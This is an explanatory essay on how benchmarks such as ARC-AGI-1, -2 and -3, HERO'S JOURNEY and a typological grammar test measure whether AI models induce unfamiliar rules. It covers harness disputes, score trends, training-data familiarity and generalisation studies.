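ARC Prize designed its official test to put a model in the position of a person who walks into a testing centre with no preparation. It argues that a general intelligence shouldn't need help built for a particular task. On this view, deciding what to remember is part of learning a game. The standard harness lets a model write any notes it can use later, so a model that records its moves but not the rule behind them has made a real mistake. Fable's score of 81.2% supports this view, because it shows a model can play most of these games well with only its notes.

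OpenAI argues that the harness kept its models from retaining their private reasoning between moves. It trains them to retain this reasoning during long tasks, as they do in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, but few would conclude that this person couldn't reason.

ARC Prize's argument partly supports OpenAI. ARC Prize objects to harnesses that contain strategies for ARC-AGI-3, but it expects the most general ideas from harness research to become part of the models, as written reasoning did. Retained reasoning and compaction are general in this sense because they contain nothing about the games. The adapter scores are therefore the better evidence on the narrower question of whether a model can discover an unstated rule by acting. The standard scores depend more on how well a model keeps notes, and the gap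 between Fable and Argon suggests that models differ a lot in this.

The harness doesn't explain every earlier failure. With both settings on, Sol still scored 38.3% on the public games, below OpenAI's estimate for the average person. Its much higher score with Zeng and colleagues' harness depended on an instruction to write each game as a program, which is the kind of strategy ARC Prize wants models to find for themselves. A low score can also be ambiguous. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and the published table doesn't show which harness the model used.

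The human scores don't show which harness is fairer, because the people tested could remember their own thoughts from earlier moves. A closer human equivalent of the standard harness would be a relay, in which a new person makes each move after reading the previous players' notes and looking at the recent frames. If such teams scored far below 100%, a model's low score under the standard harness would be much weaker evidence of poor reasoning.

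## Whether success carries over to unfamiliar rules

A solver of ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 sees the whole puzzle at once, so the dispute over what a model may remember between moves doesn't affect these scores. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 has risen from single digits to above 90% since early 2025. This is the main evidence that AI systems can now work out unfamiliar rules, but it may show only that they have become familiar with coloured-grid puzzles, which researchers have been publishing since 2019.

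### Two years of scores

In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private puzzles, and 88% with a setting that used far more computing. The version OpenAI released the following spring scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, which came out at about the same time. People showed no such drop, and about three-quarters of their attempts at ARC-AGI-2 puzzles succeeded.

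Other 2025 models had the same trouble, judging by figures from The Decoder. The table compares them with a cheap model from July 2026, whose scores come from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. The cost per puzzle is in brackets where either source gives it.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | 53.0% | 3.0% | 50 points |
| GPT-5 Mini (2025) | 54.3% ($0.12) | 4.4% ($0.20) | 50 points |
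| Grok 4 (2025) | about 68% ($1) | about 16% ($2–4) | 52 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (2026) | 89.0% ($0.02) | 61.4% ($0.04) | 28 points |

In 2025, these models could solve more than half of the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but what they had learned helped them little on the newer ones. By mid-2026 the gap had shrunk, though partly because ARC-AGI-1 scores were approaching the maximum.

The strongest general models improved faster. ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 4.5 led the commercial models on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, scoring 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% at $1.87 in spring 2026, and ARC Prize has since listed a model at 95.8%. Prices fell even more steeply among cheaper models. DeepSeek's model scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.5 at about a fiftieth of the cost.

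Scores in the competition also rose, under tighter limits. Entries can't call a commercial model, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* puts their computing budget at $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The 2025 winner scored 24.03%. Faisal reports that in December 2026 four teams passed 85% and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%.

Those 2026 results are hard to explain by leaked or memorised puzzles. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports that the winning score came from the hidden part of the test. Teams saw their semi-private scores during the competition, but the final ranking uses the private puzzles, so a team that tuned its system to the scores it saw would have tuned it to different puzzles from those that decided the ranking.

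### Learning the family of puzzles

A system can do well on puzzles it has never seen because it has practised on many others of the same kind. o3 reportedly had such practice, and the best competition entries of 2025 certainly did. Frieder recorded the coding agents' attempts so that the underlying model could learn from them.

ARC Prize itself raised this concern about the leading models in late 2025. Hidden puzzles are a good check for ordinary *overfitting*, in which a model memorises its training examples and then fails on new ones. Chollet and colleagues describe another kind, which they call knowledge-dependent overfitting. If the hidden puzzles are very similar to the public ones, a reasoning model that knows the public ones well can adapt to the hidden ones and score highly, even if it would struggle with rules of a different kind.

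ARC Prize's evidence comes from a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think received puzzles as lists of integers, with instructions that didn't mention ARC or colours. The model nevertheless wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which matches the standard ARC colour code. A model that assigned ARC's ten colour names to the ten digits at random would have a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right.

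The model had clearly seen ARC data and recognised the format. But the colour code is on many web pages and contains no information about any puzzle's rule. Recognising the format could still help, because many rules fit any set of demonstrations, and a solver that knows it is looking at an ARC puzzle can favour the sorts of rules that ARC's designers like. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much this helped, or tell whether developers had deliberately trained for the test.

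Two earlier results roughly indicate the size of the effect. GPT-5.2 kept most of its ARC-AGI-1 accuracy when Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with punctuation marks, though a model could probably still recognise the puzzles as ARC. Models did far worse on the team's P-ARC puzzles than on public ones, but the new puzzles may have been harder.

Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. It started without the general knowledge that a language model gets from text, but it beat the 2025 winner's final score. A small network can evidently do well by practicing on grid puzzles, though this model's score is still far below Chen's.

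According to The Decoder, an observer objected that Poetiq's refinement loop was specific to ARC, and Poetiq replied that only the solver was specialised and that the broader system behind it was meant for general use. That answer is reasonable, but a score on ARC can't confirm that the broader system works on other tasks.

### How new the hidden rules are

The usual reply is that each hidden puzzle has its own rule, so a solver has to work it out from a few demonstrations, however many other puzzles it has practised on. mvakde accepts that the rules differ but adds that every concept needed for ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. On this view, a new rule is a new combination of familiar concepts, such as "inside", "largest" and "recolour".

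Combining familiar concepts into a new rule still requires induction. With 50 familiar ways to select objects and 50 things to do to them, there are 2,500 possible two-part rules, and the solver has to find the one that fits the examples. This achieves less than forming a concept missing from the training data, but people solving ARC puzzles also combine concepts they already have.

People also come to the test with years of practice at handling objects, filling in colouring books and playing games like Tetris, which some participants in one study mentioned. Chollet and colleagues maintain that human reasoning isn't bound to knowledge the way a model's is. This seems too strong, since only the one person who knew Kepler's second law could solve the ARCANA puzzle based on it.

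Most people have spent little time on coloured-grid puzzles, so they have to apply what they know from elsewhere, whereas a model may have trained on the grids themselves. The cleanest test would be to train a strong language model on text with every ARC puzzle, solution and imitation removed, and then see how well it solves the puzzles. Nobody appears to have done this with a leading model, and it would be expensive.

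### Trying many combinations

In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, Pfister and Jud (2025) argue that ARC puzzles are a very specific type of problem. A system can solve them by trying huge numbers of combinations of predefined operations, such as rotating, cropping and recolouring, and checking each against the demonstrations. They think o3 did something like this with a great deal of computing power, and they object to that approach.

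Pfister and Jud argue that trying combinations of listed operations until one works can't be a basis for general intelligence, because most problems outside these puzzles come without such a list, and people often can't test a solution before they have to act on it. A doctor, for example, can't try a thousand treatments on a patient and keep the one that works. They consider a system more intelligent if it can achieve more diverse goals in more diverse worlds, more efficiently and with less knowledge.

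Their description fits the 2020 winner, which used 142 hand-written operations, much better than it fits o3. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail about how o3 works to show that it searches this way. The argument is also harder to apply to later models because computing costs have fallen so far. If a model solves a puzzle for two cents, it is doubtful that any search it does is "massive".

The point about checking answers is stronger, and Chollet and colleagues, who view the models more favourably, reach a similar conclusion. They think reasoning systems can reliably automate a task if the training data cover the knowledge it needs and the task provides feedback the system can verify. Grid puzzles meet both conditions, since any candidate rule can be checked against the demonstrations. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also expects recent models to do best where answers can be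 verified, and calls GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 impressive but says nobody knows how robust the ability behind it is.

ARC-AGI-3 weakens half of Pfister and Jud's argument. The best models now score well on its games, even though the games supply no list of operations on objects and every trial uses up an action. But the player sees what each action did, so the games don't test how well models do without feedback.

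### The same rules on larger grids

A direct way to test whether a model has learned a rule is to keep the rule and change something irrelevant to it. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, from October 2026, does this by varying the grid size with ARC-TGI's puzzle generators.

The researchers trained three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, T5Gemma with about 2 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5-MoE, which has 14.3 billion parameters but uses 2.7 billion at a time. They trained each model on 50 examples of each of 123 rules, with grids either up to 15 by 15 or larger than 16 by 16. They then tested it on new examples of nearly all the same rules at both sizes.

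| Training grids | Test grids | Qwen3 | Qwen1.5-MoE | T5Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 68.5% | 53.1% | 64.4% |
| Small | Large | 24.3% | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| Large | Large | 65% | 42.4% | 33.9% |
| Large | Small | 51.4% | 36.4% | 45% |

All three models did much worse on large grids after training on small ones. The drop was smaller when they trained on large grids and were tested on small ones, and T5Gemma did better on the small grids than on the large ones. A general rule such as "move each object down one cell" should work at both sizes, so the models had either learned something narrower or couldn't carry out the rule on a longer input.

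Random copying errors alone could cause a large drop in scores on bigger grids. If a model infers the rule correctly but gets about one cell in 600 wrong at random, it would complete 68.5% of 15-by-15 grids without an error, but only about 22% of 30-by-30 grids, which have four times as many cells. Qwen3's actual drop was close to this. But Qwen3 got 65% right on large grids after training on them, so large grids don't have to cause so many errors. We can't tell from the scores alone whether Qwen3 lost the rule or made copying errors.

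The models also did badly on the original ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Qwen3's best accuracy was 54.4% on new examples of rules it was trained on but 3.5% on the evaluation puzzles. Qwen1.5-MoE fell from 32.8% to 2.75%, and T5Gemma from 21.1% to 2.0%. These are the best scores from many checkpoints, so if anything they overstate the models' accuracy. The evaluation puzzles are also harder, so unfamiliarity isn't the only possible cause of the drop.

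Training on more rules helped somewhat. Increasing the number of training rules from 60 to 193 raised Qwen3's accuracy on the same 50 test rules from 39.3% to 51.6%. Qwen1.5-MoE gained about six points and T5Gemma between five and six. Some of what the models learned from one rule therefore carried over to others, but the gains came from only some of the 50 test rules.

The form of the answer also affected accuracy. Qwen1.5-MoE got 33.7% right when it answered directly and 59.0% when it wrote a Python function for a computer to run. A program that loops over all the rows can handle any number of them, so testing the programs on larger grids would have been a good way to find out whether the models had the rule, but the published size comparison doesn't include this test.

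These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers had fine-tuned them on grid puzzles. The results show how a high score on familiar rules can hide narrow learning, but they are weak evidence about whether GPT-5.5 or Fable would have the same problem.

### Choosing a weapon from old stories

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested rule induction with HERO'S JOURNEY, a set of text games, instead of grids. A warrior has to defeat a guardian, and the records of earlier warriors show what worked against other guardians. The model reads those records and then plays by typing actions such as travelling, buying a weapon and fighting.

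Each guardian has a class and a role, and a hidden rule connects them to what the warrior needs. In one version, the class determines the weapon's size and the role determines its colour. If rangers require colossal weapons and berserkers require grey ones, a guardian who is both requires a colossal grey weapon, even if no earlier warrior met that combination. In other versions, two sizes add up, one attribute changes what the other controls, or a particular role overrides everything else. Four more games use the same kinds of rules to determine which extra steps the warrior must take and in what order.

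The records contain enough information to work out the intended rule, along with some irrelevant stories. The score rewards finding the answer early. If trying everything would take $n$ attempts and the model succeeds on attempt $t$, its efficiency is

$$e = \frac{n/t - 1}{n - 1}.$$

With nine possible attempts, a model scores 1 for succeeding on the first, 0.25 for the third and 0 for the ninth. The final score is the average efficiency multiplied by the share of games the model wins.

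The team tested six models: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.5-27B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Llama 4 Maverick. People beat the strongest of these by 13% on this score and by 30% at describing the rule. The human figures come from only seven people, who each tried a small part of the test, and none of the six models was its developer's strongest. The gap between people and the best current models may therefore be smaller, or may have closed.

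The way scores changed with the number of records is more informative than the size of the gap. The team gave GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B different numbers of records. On four of the eight games, scores rose until there were just enough records to determine the rule, then levelled off, even with twice as many. If more text or more examples helped in general, scores should have kept rising, so this is fairly good evidence that the models were inferring the rule.

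One game, in which one attribute changed what the other controlled, showed the opposite pattern. Scores peaked with an incomplete set of records and then fell as more were added. The team attributes this to copying. A model that picks at random from the weapons in the records succeeds a third of the time when they mention three weapons, one of them right, but only a sixth of the time when complete records mention six. The models' scores followed this pattern, so their early success had little to do with the rule.

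Replacing the attribute names with made-up words changed the results very little for GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-5.4-mini had more trouble using the rule over several moves. When it only had to name the answer, its accuracy was about 10 points higher than its game score for weapon rules and 27 points higher for rules about steps. These gaps somewhat overstate the difficulty, because the game score gives less credit for late successes. On rules about steps, Qwen3.5-27B did better by playing than by answering directly, probably because it could try things and see what happened.

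### The grammar of unnamed languages

Grammar provides rules that nobody designed for a test. In *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026) gave models sentences in an unnamed language with English translations and asked them a question about its grammar, such as whether numerals come before or after nouns. In Hausa, for example, "three months" is *watanni uku*, literally "months three". The correct answers came from a database that linguists had compiled.

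The main test gave Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna between 16 and 1,024 sentence pairs. It covered 195 languages and 22 grammatical features that sentences can reveal. With 16 pairs, the models could name between 59% and 80% of the languages, so their apparent initial success could have come from what they already knew.

Shuffling the translations so that each sentence had the wrong one confirmed the suspicion. With up to 128 pairs, shuffling changed the two open models' accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Gemma explained the meaning of one word by citing a sentence about an unrelated subject. Luna answered 82.6% of the questions correctly when given only the language's name, and adding the sentences barely improved its accuracy.

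Zhang and colleagues then disguised 127 of the languages with a cipher that replaced both letters and accents, because accents can identify a language such as Polish. Gemma could no longer name any of the disguised languages, and Qwen could name almost none. Correct translations now helped. With 128 pairs, shuffling the translations lowered Gemma's score by 5.3 points and Qwen's by 6.1.

A further experiment suggests that the models were giving answers that fit the translation language, rather than inducing the rules of the disguised one. The team replaced the English translations with translations into 14 other languages, one at a time. Both open models became more likely to give the answer that was true of the translation language, by 20 points for Gemma and 14 for Qwen, but no more likely to give the one that was true of the disguised language. With Japanese translations, in which verbs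 come last, Gemma answered that verbs come last for 74% of the languages where they don't, compared with 15% without translations. English translations had seemed to help because the right answer is also true of English on 62% of the questions.

In the last test, the team used undisguised text from 24 languages that none of the models could usually identify, and asked about all the features in the database. Always giving the most common answer among the world's languages would be right 74.8% of the time. Neither open model beat that, no matter how many sentences it was given. On the 952 questions where the most common answer was wrong, Gemma's accuracy fell from 41.0% with only the language's name to 36.7% with 16 sentence pairs, and Qwen's fell from 46.6% to 35.5%.

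In Bayesian terms, the models relied too much on their priors and too little on the examples. This error could go unnoticed on grid puzzles, because a solver that shares the designer's sense of what makes a rule natural will usually be right. Languages reveal the error because they weren't designed to match anyone's expectations.

The test may be harder than the puzzles for other reasons. The sentences come from general translation collections, and some don't contain the evidence a question requires, whereas ARC's designers choose demonstrations to reveal the rule. The team didn't test people on the same material, and most people without training in linguistics would probably find it very hard. The two models with the clearest failures have 27 and 31 billion parameters and had to work from the text without running code. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving models programs that align words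 and count word orders.
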